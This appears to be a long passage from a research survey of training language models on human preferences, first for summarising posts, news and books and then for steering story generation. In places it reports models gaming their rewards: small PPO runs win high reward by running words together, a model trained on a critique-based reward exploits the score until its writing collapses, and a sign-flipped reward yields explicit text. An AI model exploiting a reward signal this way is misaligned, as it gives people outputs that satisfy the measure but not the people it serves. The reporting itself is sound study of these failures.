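| | Researchers with each other | Researchers with labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 0.47 | 0.28 (or 0.17) |
| 2020, better of two | 0.46 | 0.54 |

This comparison is rough because the summaries differed between the two projects. Still, the researchers seem to have found the task about equally subjective both times, while the labelers' agreement with them at least doubled, if the higher 2019 figure is roughly accurate.

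The public dataset has 64,832 comparisons, about as many as the 60,000 labels used for the largest 2019 models. But the new models were much bigger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and went through SFT before PPO. The team also filtered the Reddit data, keeping 123,169 posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because very short references were usually poor. They aimed for model summaries of under 48 tokens. Labelers worked thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning on the larger model took the equivalent of 320 days on one graphics processor.

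So much changed at once that it is hard to say which change stopped the copying. The 2019 results suggest that starting from SFT was much of the reason, since the model trained with SFT and then PPO already copied little. Its problem was inaccuracy, which a larger model that paraphrases well would help with. Without better labels, the researchers would have had little reason to trust a high win rate.

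### Results on Reddit posts

After preference training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model won 61% of its comparisons with the human-written references, while a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model ten times its size won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model won about 70%. Both preference-trained models beat the roughly 50% expected of an SFT model that imitated the references perfectly. Stiennon and colleagues did not test how well SFT would do if labelers spent the same amount of time writing better examples.

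Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, with the largest gap on coverage. The larger preference-trained model got a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

One of the paper's examples is a post by a 20-year-old who wants advice about a date. The SFT summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago and a trip to the beach, and includes a question about what to bring. The preference-trained summary adds that this is his first ever date, that it is tomorrow, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous and excited. It leaves out how they met.

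Did the new models still copy? Stiennon and colleagues measured how many of a summary's word pairs also occurred, in the same order, in the post. At 6.7 billion parameters the overlap was 49% for SFT and 46% after preference training. At 1.3 billion it rose slightly, from 49% to 53%. All these figures are below those for the pretrained models without fine-tuning, which ranged from 61% to 76%. And simple copying rules did badly with the new labelers on Reddit posts, where lead-3 had beaten the references by 97% to 3% a year earlier. (The 2020 references were also better, thanks to the filtering.)

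Labelers can still prefer the less accurate of two summaries. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 fears that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses at all, but it also covered her worries about the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers had picked this example because it was hard, and it shows that labelers sometimes have to choose between a fuller summary and a more accurate one.

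### How much of the gain was length?

The preference-trained models wrote summaries that were longer than the references, and longer summaries can include more information. That could explain why coverage improved most, so Stiennon and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length.

They fitted a statistical model to the human comparisons. In essence, it gives each system a quality score q and adds a term for length:

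P(1 preferred to 2) = σ( q₁ − q₂ + b × log(length₁ / length₂) ).

The number b measures how much people favour the longer summary, whichever system wrote it. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero, so the win rate depends only on the quality scores. This win rate is the length-controlled preference.

On this measure the larger model's win rate against the references fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size, but the preference-trained model still did better than the SFT model at every summary length.

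Whether the missing third was a real improvement depends on what a summary is for. Within a limit of 48 tokens, a summary that tells the reader more is arguably better, and the labelers evidently thought so, but someone who wanted the shortest possible summary would disagree. There is also some evidence that the reward model gave length more weight than people did. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version about three quarters of the time, but the larger reward model gave it the higher score only about two thirds of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the figure was 89% for both.

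### News articles without news training

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the Reddit-trained models could summarise other kinds of text by giving them CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, with no further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. All the OpenAI models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters, and T5 is a pretrained model from Google.

| Summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
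|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT and preference training on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, SFT on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, preference training on Reddit posts closed about 85% of the gap in scores between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Reddit and SFT on news, even though its summaries were much shorter than those of the news-trained model. SFT on Reddit seems not to have helped with news at all, since the pretrained model scored 4.60 when prompted with a few good summaries. The qualities that labelers rewarded on Reddit were evidently useful for news as well.

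Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained model would score even higher if it wrote more, because its longer summaries got better ratings. That is plausible, but it is a projection, because few of the model's summaries were close to 300 characters long.

Lead-3 came first again, this time with labelers whom the researchers trusted. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 of 143 cases in which they had rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the reference, and mostly agreed with them. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the newspaper had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Length also helped lead-3, but after adjusting for length, the researchers still estimated lead-3's quality at 5.68, slightly above the references.

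The news references were flawed, so some of the labelers who preferred copied sentences to them may have been right, which makes the 2019 result look somewhat better. The same problem makes the 84% win rate over those references less impressive, and it is why the 2020 team trained on Reddit, where copying the opening was not enough to do well.

### ROUGE or a reward model as the target

Böhm and colleagues had made a small comparison of ROUGE with a learned reward, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues made a larger one. They used best-of-n sampling, in which the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post and either ROUGE or a reward model selected the best. Labelers then compared the selected summaries with the reference summaries.

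Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked early and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. This is striking because ROUGE had the unfair advantage of using the human-written reference, which the reward models never received. (Selecting or training too hard on a reward model eventually makes summaries worse as well.)

ROUGE was also less useful for comparing better summaries. When both summaries came from an SFT model, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from the preference-trained model, they did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The larger reward model still matched the labelers' choice 62% of the time, about as often as labelers matched each other on these very similar summaries. On Reddit posts, the preference-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT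 models, which people liked less.

The researchers also tested what the reward models responded to. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, though the swap would barely change the ROUGE score.

Other tests found weaknesses in the reward models. The larger one scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in 42% of cases. Another test took reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, which makes no sense there. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the larger one. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that a good summary often ends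 with such a question.

### Two open replications

The public dataset let other groups repeat the training without hiring labelers. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used it in *trlX* to test their free reinforcement learning software on open models with up to 20 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons, then asked human annotators to choose between summaries by a PPO model and summaries by an SFT model of the same size. At about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, annotators preferred the PPO summaries more than 70% of the time. The SFT model again scored slightly higher on ROUGE.

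This result can't be compared with OpenAI's 70% against the reference summaries, but it addresses Ziegler and colleagues' concern about having the same people train and judge a model. OpenAI's labelers supplied the preferences, and different people judged the results.

Havrilla and colleagues also tried implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which needs less computation because it learns from a fixed collection of summaries marked +1 or −1, without generating new ones during training. It did slightly worse than PPO. Its summaries were clearly shorter than the SFT model's, but annotators often preferred them because they covered the key points better. So a model can learn from human preferences to write better summaries without making them longer.

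Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, followed OpenAI's procedure much more closely. They trained models from the open Pythia family with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, running each size four times from different random starting points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judged each summary against the human-written reference. Larger models won more often, as they had at OpenAI, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time.

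Because GPT-3.5 was the judge, the comparison between models is more informative than the 80% figure. PPO summaries were again longer than SFT summaries, and win rates rose with length, either because GPT-3.5 is biased towards long summaries or because long summaries are better. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, PPO still did better than SFT across the whole range of lengths.

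Their repeated runs also show how unreliable the method can be for small models. Two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters drifted far from the SFT model and got higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. These models had started running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". A single run could have made the method look better or worse than it was.

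Training was steadier at larger sizes, but the reward model could still miss a serious error. In one printed example, a woman turns up the television and wakes her child, who retaliates by playing "Gangnam Style" loudly enough to shake the walls. In the 1-billion-parameter PPO model's summary, the mother makes the wall-shaking noise. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored this summary 1.33, almost the same as the 1.34 it gave the accurate summary by the post's author.

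## Could the method summarise whole books?

In 2021, OpenAI extended preference training from Reddit posts to whole novels. The models wrote recognisable summaries, and reinforcement learning improved them, but people who had read the books rated few of them as highly as summaries written by a person. Later models summarised short news articles as well as freelance writers did. On longer and harder texts, human-written summaries were still better than those from the leading models of early 2026.

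### Splitting a book into short tasks

A labeler has to know a book to compare two summaries of it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found that reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more. They estimated that the time needed for 100,000 of their labels would have been enough to summarise at most 2,000 books. Their models, which came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words.

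The team's solution was to build the summary in stages:

1. A simple program cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it can.
2. The model summarises each chunk in up to 128 tokens. Its input also includes summaries of the preceding chunks, which supply some of the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarises the result.
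4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries, the model summarises those, and so on until only one summary is left.

Take an invented novel of 100,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, it has about 133,000 tokens.

| Stage | Summaries written | Longest input, in tokens | Longest summary, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of the novel | 222 | 600 | 128 |
| Groups of 12 summaries | 19 | 12 × 128 = 1,536 | 192 |
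| Groups of 6 or 7 | 3 | 7 × 192 = 1,344 | 384 |
| The last 3 | 1 | 3 × 384 = 1,152 | 384 |

The model writes 245 summaries, and the last has at most about 290 words. Labelers never have to summarise more than about 1,150 words in a single task, so each label takes minutes.

Every stage is a summarising task, so one model can do them all. Wu and colleagues trained models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, following the 2020 procedure but with SFT on summaries that labelers wrote. They trained first on the opening chunks of each book, because the later stages need decent summaries as input. Then they added the first group of joined summaries, and finally the rest of the book.

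They also changed how labelers dealt with length, which had accounted for part of the gains in 2020. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, the labeler had to judge which was better for its length. Under this rule, length had no significant effect on quality.

### How readers rated the summaries

For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the models' pretraining data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

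The best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got those marks too, so Wu and colleagues say that the model matched human quality on about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

The book models did worse against human summaries than the preference-trained models of 2020, which beat the human-written references on Reddit, but they had a harder task and were compared with much better summaries. The Reddit references were short notes that people had added to their own posts, while the human book summaries were written by trained labelers who had just read the whole book.

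Reinforcement learning clearly beat SFT at 175 billion parameters, and by a smaller margin at 6 billion. But the reinforcement-trained models had learned from many more labels, so the team ran a separate test on single chunks with the smaller model. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as SFT on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than SFT on 20,000 written summaries.

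Comparisons were also quicker to collect. Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time, and making a comparison took 1.8 minutes. At those rates, 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,380 hours, while 20,000 summaries take about 2,170. Stiennon and colleagues had left open whether SFT would catch up with reinforcement learning if labelers spent the same time writing good examples. It didn't on this task, although reinforcement learning did better than SFT in quality only once there were plenty of examples.

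### Answering questions from the summaries

A summary that covers a story well should let a reader answer questions about the story. Wu and colleagues tested their model's summaries this way with NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. They gave a separate question-answering model the summaries in place of the original text and scored its answers by ROUGE-L.

The score was 21.0 with the summaries from the second-to-last stage and 18.5 with only the final summary. The best earlier system, which searched the full text, scored 32.0, and several others scored between 6 and 23. The summaries evidently kept a lot of useful information, and the last stage lost some of it.

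One weakness of the test is that GPT-3 answered the questions extremely well with no summary, presumably because the stories were in its pretraining data. The summarising model started from GPT-3, so some of what it wrote may have come from memory too. When the team gave it a Harry Potter book with many of the names changed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. The ratings of the 2020 books are better evidence, because the model couldn't have remembered their plots.

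### A list of events

The summaries often read as a list of events with nothing to connect them. The SFT model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* goes from the brutality of politics to a woman called Laura with advanced breast cancer, and then to oil supplies in the Middle East, without explaining who Laura is. The reinforcement-trained model's best summary is easier to follow, but it starts with the 2008 election victory, whereas a summary written by a labeler also covers Obama's childhood, his marriage and the campaign.

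Labelers said the summaries' most frequent and serious fault was confusing the characters. The next was failing to pick out what mattered. For example, one summary of the memoir never mentioned that Obama had been president.

Many of these faults come from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. The next stage works from the summary alone, so neither the model nor the labeler can discover the mistake. Labelers judged each summary only against its immediate input, and therefore counted a faithful summary of a false statement as accurate.

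Summaries also lose information that looks unimportant at the time. A clue in a detective story may matter only 200 pages later, and a growing resentment may show in details too small for any chapter summary. Even obviously important details must be kept at every stage to reach the final summary. If each of the four stages of summarising the invented novel kept such a detail 80% of the time, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of these details would remain at the end.

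Training on the later stages might have helped the model write a more connected account, but Wu and colleagues found this difficult. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made the labels noisier. A model trained only on the first chunks and the first group of joined summaries did as well on whole books as one trained on every stage. The last 175-billion-parameter model, which had the most training data, was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team never found out why.

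The models' summaries of non-fiction tended to be rated higher. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and all six were among the 11 whose summaries had the highest average ratings.

### News summaries after 2021

In 2022, researchers began to test general models that follow written instructions. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, gave one of OpenAI's, text-davinci-002, an article and asked for a summary in three sentences or one. They compared it with BRIO, a specialised model fine-tuned on reference summaries, and T0, a model fine-tuned on many tasks. Three people chose the best summary of each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 from the BBC. These are the shares of articles on which the majority picked each model (ties were possible):

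| Model | CNN | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 58% | 57% |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% |
| T0 | 8% | 30% |

The models ranked very differently on ROUGE-L. On older CNN articles with references, text-davinci-002 scored 24.7 and BRIO scored 31.4. The gap was 20 points on BBC articles.

One reason is that the reference summaries were bad. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had people rate the outputs of ten language models on the two standard news datasets, and most systems beat the references. Raters judged only 37% of the BBC references faithful to the article. The BBC dataset uses the opening of each article as its summary and removes it from the text, so the summary often contains facts missing from the remaining text.

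Zhang and colleagues then paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles properly. The scores for coherence and relevance are out of 5.

| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| OpenAI's instruction-following model | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

In direct comparisons, six annotators split about evenly between the writers' summaries and the model's. They barely agreed with one another (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although each had fairly stable tastes. One annotator, who had also been a writer on the project and had rarely copied from the articles, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied far more.

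The weak news references also cast doubt on earlier comparisons with SFT. The SFT models learned from these references, so some of reinforcement learning's lead on news may have come from avoiding bad examples. The experiment on single chunks of books is more convincing because trained labelers wrote its SFT examples.

The news results also do not show that reinforcement learning improved the summaries. A small instruction-following model, which Zhang and colleagues assumed had 350 million parameters, beat the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on coherence and relevance, so further training mattered more than size. But OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human feedback, better example summaries or practice on many tasks may explain the gain.

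### Summaries in 2026

In the most direct recent comparison, however, annotators usually preferred summaries written by people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese literary texts, scientific papers, groups of news articles, videos of academic talks and European Union law. Annotators ranked the summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and placed the human-written summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence.

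The earlier tie was on single news articles, where copying a few well-chosen sentences can produce a fairly good summary. The new texts are mostly longer or harder, so the results don't mean that models have become worse since 2023. The human lead grew when Liu and colleagues used newly written summaries that the models could not have seen in training. Their figures combine all five kinds of text, so there is no separate result for novels.

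Models no longer need to split a novel into chunks. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, used nine models that can each take in more than 500,000 tokens, and compared their summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. Another language model matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24% and GPT-5.4 only 17%, while the smaller models skipped between 29% and 45%. (These averages include summaries that the models wrote from the title alone.)

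Most of the models gave too much space to the ending, and having the full text made this worse. In 2021, labelers had instead complained that OpenAI's model concentrated on the earlier parts of a book. Hicke and colleagues measured which chapters a summary covers, not whether it describes them correctly.

Having the full text doesn't always help a model summarise a book. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries written from the full text were usually better, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet* and a few others, the ones written from memory were often better.

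Checking a book summary for accuracy is still expensive. In *Evaluating faithfulness and content selection* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues reduced the cost by hiring people who had already read newly published books to check individual claims in models' summaries. They found that most false claims concerned events or the state of a character, and that showing that they were false usually took indirect reasoning about the story. Language models used as checkers were poor at spotting these claims.

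Zhong and Litman, in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, also found that checking summaries of long documents automatically remains difficult. *LongNovel* (2026) tests such checks on novels by having language models insert errors into human-written summaries, but two people still had to compare 204 of the test summaries with the source text.

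## Did reinforcement learning make better stories?

A story has no source to check it against, as a summary does, so researchers set narrower targets in the early experiments. Between 2018 and 2022, they used reinforcement learning to make a plot reach a chosen event, a sentence cheerful or vivid, or a short passage show a chosen trait. Each worked to some extent, though researchers asked readers whether the stories were good in only a few of the tests. In 2025 and 2026, people preferred excerpts and chapters written with the help of reinforcement learning to those from comparison models. For complete stories, the best recent result comes from choosing among drafts, without reinforcement learning.

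### Reaching a chosen event

In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) wanted to control how a plot ends. They trained a recurrent network on soap-opera-like film plots, which they had reduced to events consisting of a subject, a class of verb, an object and one further detail. A plot succeeded if it ended with a verb from a chosen class. The two classes were "marry" and "admire", and the team took "admire" to stand for falling in love.

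If the reward came only at the goal, most plots would earn nothing and the model would have little to learn from. The team therefore used reward shaping, which also pays for steps along the way. Their program went through the training plots and scored every verb by how close to the goal it tends to appear. Each plot that contains both verbs adds

length of the plot − number of events between the verb and the goal.

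Suppose that in a plot of ten events two people meet, and two events later one of them falls in love. "Meet" gets 8 points. If somebody leaves seven events before the goal, "leave" gets 3. Common verbs collect points from many plots, so a second score measures how often a verb's appearances come before the goal at all. (The published reward multiplies the logarithms of the two scores. The logarithm of a proportion is never above zero, so as printed one of the scores would count in the wrong direction. The program presumably rescaled them first.)

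A model trained on this reward could still jump straight to the goal. To prevent that, the researchers sorted the verbs into clusters by their reward. During training, each new event had to use a verb from the next cluster towards the goal.

| Plots | End in "admire" | End in "marry" |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots kept out of training | 20% | 25% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 36% | 40% |
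| Reinforcement learning without clusters | 16% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning with clusters | 94% | 93% |

Without the clusters, reinforcement learning made the model worse at reaching the goal. The successful version learned from events whose verbs the program had restricted, so its success came more from that restriction than from trial and error.

Lists of bare events are hard to enjoy as stories, so Tambwekar and colleagues trained 26 people to rewrite them in plain sentences. About 150 readers then rated the stories. They agreed more strongly that the reinforcement-trained stories had a plausible order and followed a single plot. Ratings did not differ significantly on quality, enjoyment or whether each sentence made sense next to its neighbours. The test used only five stories from each system, which the researchers point out may not be representative.

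One successful plot starts with the death of a cousin, later has some people robbing a pack, and ends with "They adored the party." Although nobody falls in love, the plot reached its goal because "adore" is in the "admire" class of verbs.

### The same reward on a more fluent model

In *Goal-Directed Story Generation*, Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021) tried the same reward on a small version of GPT-2, which could write readable sentences. They fine-tuned it on science fiction plots and then trained it with PPO to reach a goal verb within 15 sentences of a given opening.

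Another approach left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a separate network to choose its sentences. At each step GPT-2 generated 25 candidates, and the selector picked one. The selector, also trained by reinforcement learning, used a running list of the story's characters and objects and the relations between them.

| Model | Reach "admire" | Reach "discover" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without reinforcement learning | 17% | 19% |
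| GPT-2 trained with PPO | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-2 with the trained selector | 92% | 98% |

The number of candidates could account for most of the selector's success. If GPT-2 reaches "admire" within 15 sentences in 17% of stories, its chance is about 1.2% per sentence. With 25 candidates at each of 15 steps, it gets 375 attempts. A program that took a goal sentence whenever one turned up would succeed about 99% of the time. Any real contribution by the selector must therefore be in the sentences leading up to the goal.

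To test that, 64 people compared pairs of stories. They found the PPO-trained model less repetitive than GPT-2 without reinforcement learning, but worse on grammar, on the order of events and on whether each sentence followed from the last. For the "discover" goal, 16% thought that the PPO story's sentences fitted together better and 55% chose the untrained model's. (The rest called it a tie.)

The selector's stories beat the untrained model's on all four questions, but the comparison favoured the selector in two ways. The researchers used only openings from which the trained systems had reached the goal. The selector's stories were also shorter, averaging about five sentences against about 15 for the untrained model, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues noticed that stories drifted further off topic as they got longer.

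### Cheerful and vivid sentences

Before turning to summaries, Ziegler and colleagues describe two simpler tasks, in which the model had to continue a passage of fiction in a particular style. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of stories not formally published. The model then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and added up to 24 more, roughly a sentence.

Labelers picked the best of four continuations, which meant the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices.

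| Opponent | Cheerful | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| A model trained on a classifier of product reviews | 77% | not tested |
| A model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| A model with labels collected throughout training | 50% | 48% |

These are large gains from very little data. Using four times as many choices made almost no difference. Nor did collecting new labels on the model's outputs as it trained, though this had mattered for summaries. The labels were also fairly noisy. On the cheerful task, two labelers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. One likely reason so little data was enough is that a pretrained model can already tell happy text from sad text, so the reward model only had to learn which to reward.

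The product-review comparison shows that an automatic reward can miss what people want, even when it seems close to what they were asked to pick. The team trained a classifier to predict whether an Amazon review was positive and used its score as the reward. Labelers preferred the model trained on their own choices to the one trained on this reward in 77% of cases, probably because praise for a product reads differently from a happy scene in a novel.

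The style training relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent. When the researchers trained a model on the review classifier without the penalty, its continuations began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

In one printed excerpt, three people go to a police station about some men who have terrified the local villagers. Before training, GPT-2 continues with ordinary questions at the counter. After the successful training, all three sample continuations have the policeman smiling at the visitors. The labelers' instructions did not cover whether a smile suits the scene. The repeated smile may also reflect a loss of variety, a common side effect of this training. The experiment shows that a few thousand choices by labelers can set the tone of a sentence, but a sentence is too short to show whether a story improved.

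### A reward with the wrong sign

During this work, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured whatever labelers liked least. Normally such a mistake produces gibberish, because reversing the whole penalised reward also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. Here the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well. The two mistakes cancelled out for the penalty, which went on keeping the text fluent. In the notation used earlier, training aimed for a policy proportional to

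ρ(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β).

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. But the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull.

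The accident is useful evidence about the method. The rule meant to keep explicit text out of the winning continuations became equally effective at producing it when one sign was reversed.

### A reward learned from critiques

Collecting thousands of comparisons for every style a user might want would be slow. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) tried to get many rewards from one model. They used CARP, which Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) had trained in *Cut the CARP* to match passages of fiction with readers' comments on them.

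The training data consisted of 1,378,696 pairs of passages and critiques, drawn from more than 80,000 stories that people had critiqued passage by passage. The researchers masked any quotation from the passage and replaced the names to keep the model from matching pairs by their shared words.

CARP contains two networks. One turns a passage into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a critique, and the score is the similarity between the two lists. In contrastive training, the model receives 2,048 passage-critique pairs at a time and learns to give each passage a higher score with its own critique than with any of the others.

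Take a batch of only three. A passage about a storm has the critique "lovely imagery", and the other critiques are "this drags" and "who is speaking here?" If the model's scaled scores for the three are 3, 1 and 0, the chance it gives to the right critique is

exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.84,

and the loss is −log 0.84 = 0.17. This is the formula for comparing two outputs, extended to more options. No labeler has to say which passage is better, because the pairing itself is the label.

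Matiana and colleagues checked CARP by asking 200 people which of nine short reviews suited each story. The largest version of CARP came closer to people's answers than the other language models they tried, but the test covered only seven stories.

To use CARP as a reward, a user writes a critique that the story should fit, and passages that fit it better get a higher reward. Castricato and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT-2 with 750 million parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on five-sentence stories about everyday events. They then used PPO to train the model on CARP's score, having it start from five tokens of a story and write at most 60 more.

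The results were erratic. CARP gave most passages middling scores, which provided little signal for PPO to separate good attempts from bad ones. The model learned nothing from some critiques, while for others it learned to exploit the score and its writing collapsed.

The repair was to replace the free choice of critique with a short list of labels:

1. A clustering program sorted the critiques into 91 groups of similar comments. (It could not place about half of them.)
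2. The researchers read samples from the groups, named them, and chose six that were clearly distinct, including music, fighting and vivid imagery.
3. They retrained part of CARP on 1,000 examples per label. In place of a written critique, the new version learned a string of numbers to stand for each label.
4. The new version gives a probability to each label, and the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability of the one wanted.

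If the model gives a passage a 90% probability of being "imagery", the reward is −0.11. At 30%, the reward is −1.20, a large enough difference for PPO to learn from. The team also made a version with labels for whether the main character is good, neutral or evil.

### Recognisable, but is it any good?

In the final test, 25 readers each read 44 short passages and chose the best-fitting label for each. The table shows how often they chose the intended label. GeDi uses a second model to steer a model's choice of words. GPT-NeoX-20B is a pretrained model over 20 times larger than the GPT-2 used here, and its prompt included the intended trait.

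| Model | Topic (six options) | Main character (three options) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, prompted | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained on the original CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on the repaired CARP | 61.5% | 67.5% |

If the passages were spread evenly, each model had about 180 judgments on topics, with a sampling error of nearly 4 points. So the lead of about 13 points over the much larger model is probably real. The repair's 8-point gain on topics could be luck, though the bigger gain on characters suggests it helped.

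All these figures measure whether readers can recognise a trait, and a reader can correctly pick "imagery" for a badly written passage. One of the printed examples describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". Most readers would identify that as an attempt at imagery, although "criseness" is not a word.

The test also closely resembles the reward. Training pushed the model towards passages that a classifier could assign to one of six labels, and readers then sorted the passages using the same six labels. A passage that heavily exaggerated its topic would do well in both. Castricato and colleagues add that they chose the six labels because they are easy to tell apart, so the results are close to the best that could be expected. They also say that CARP can't evaluate anything that develops over a longer stretch of text, which includes most of what makes a plot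 work.

### Can a reward model tell which story is better?

By 2025, language models could write fluent stories of some length on request, and the obvious next step was to train them with a reward for story quality. That requires a reward model that can recognise a good story. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this ability with 1,133 story ideas, each paired with one preferred story and three rejected ones.

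| Judge | Picked the preferred story |
|---|---|
| QRM, the weakest reward model tested | 14.9% |
| Guessing | 25% |
| ArmoRM, the best existing reward model | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as judge | 66.3% |
| StoryReward, trained for this purpose | 75.0% |

Four of the eight existing reward models did better than guessing, and four did worse. Training a policy on one of the four that did worse would do little to move it towards the preferred kind of story, and might move it away. Most existing reward models are built for general use, and may not measure what people want from fiction.

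These preferences may not fully reflect human judgment, because four language models ranked the machine-written candidates first. People checked the majority's ranking and made their own only where the models strongly disagreed. A judge can therefore score well partly by ranking candidates as other language models do.

For some of the story ideas, the test counts a human writer's story as the right answer. Existing reward models did noticeably worse on these, and Xia and colleagues conclude that such models are biased towards machine-written text. This fits a finding they cite from Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024), that stories by language models were three to ten times less likely than those by professional writers to pass experts' tests. If reward models score machine-written stories higher than human ones, training on those scores will not close that gap.

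StoryReward did better on the human-written stories, but it may have done so by learning to recognise human authorship, which is simpler than judging quality. In about 30,000 of its roughly 100,000 training pairs, the preferred story was a human original and the rejected one was a machine's rewrite of it. The researchers checked on 20 examples that the originals were better.

A further experiment avoids this problem because every story came from the same language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 ideas, human annotators ranked them, and each reward model picked the story it scored highest. In comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward's choice was the worse one in fewer than 30% of cases. This is best-of-n with n = 16, applied to complete stories. Choosing among the stories did not improve the model's writing, but the user would see a better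 story.

### Training on screenwriters' choices

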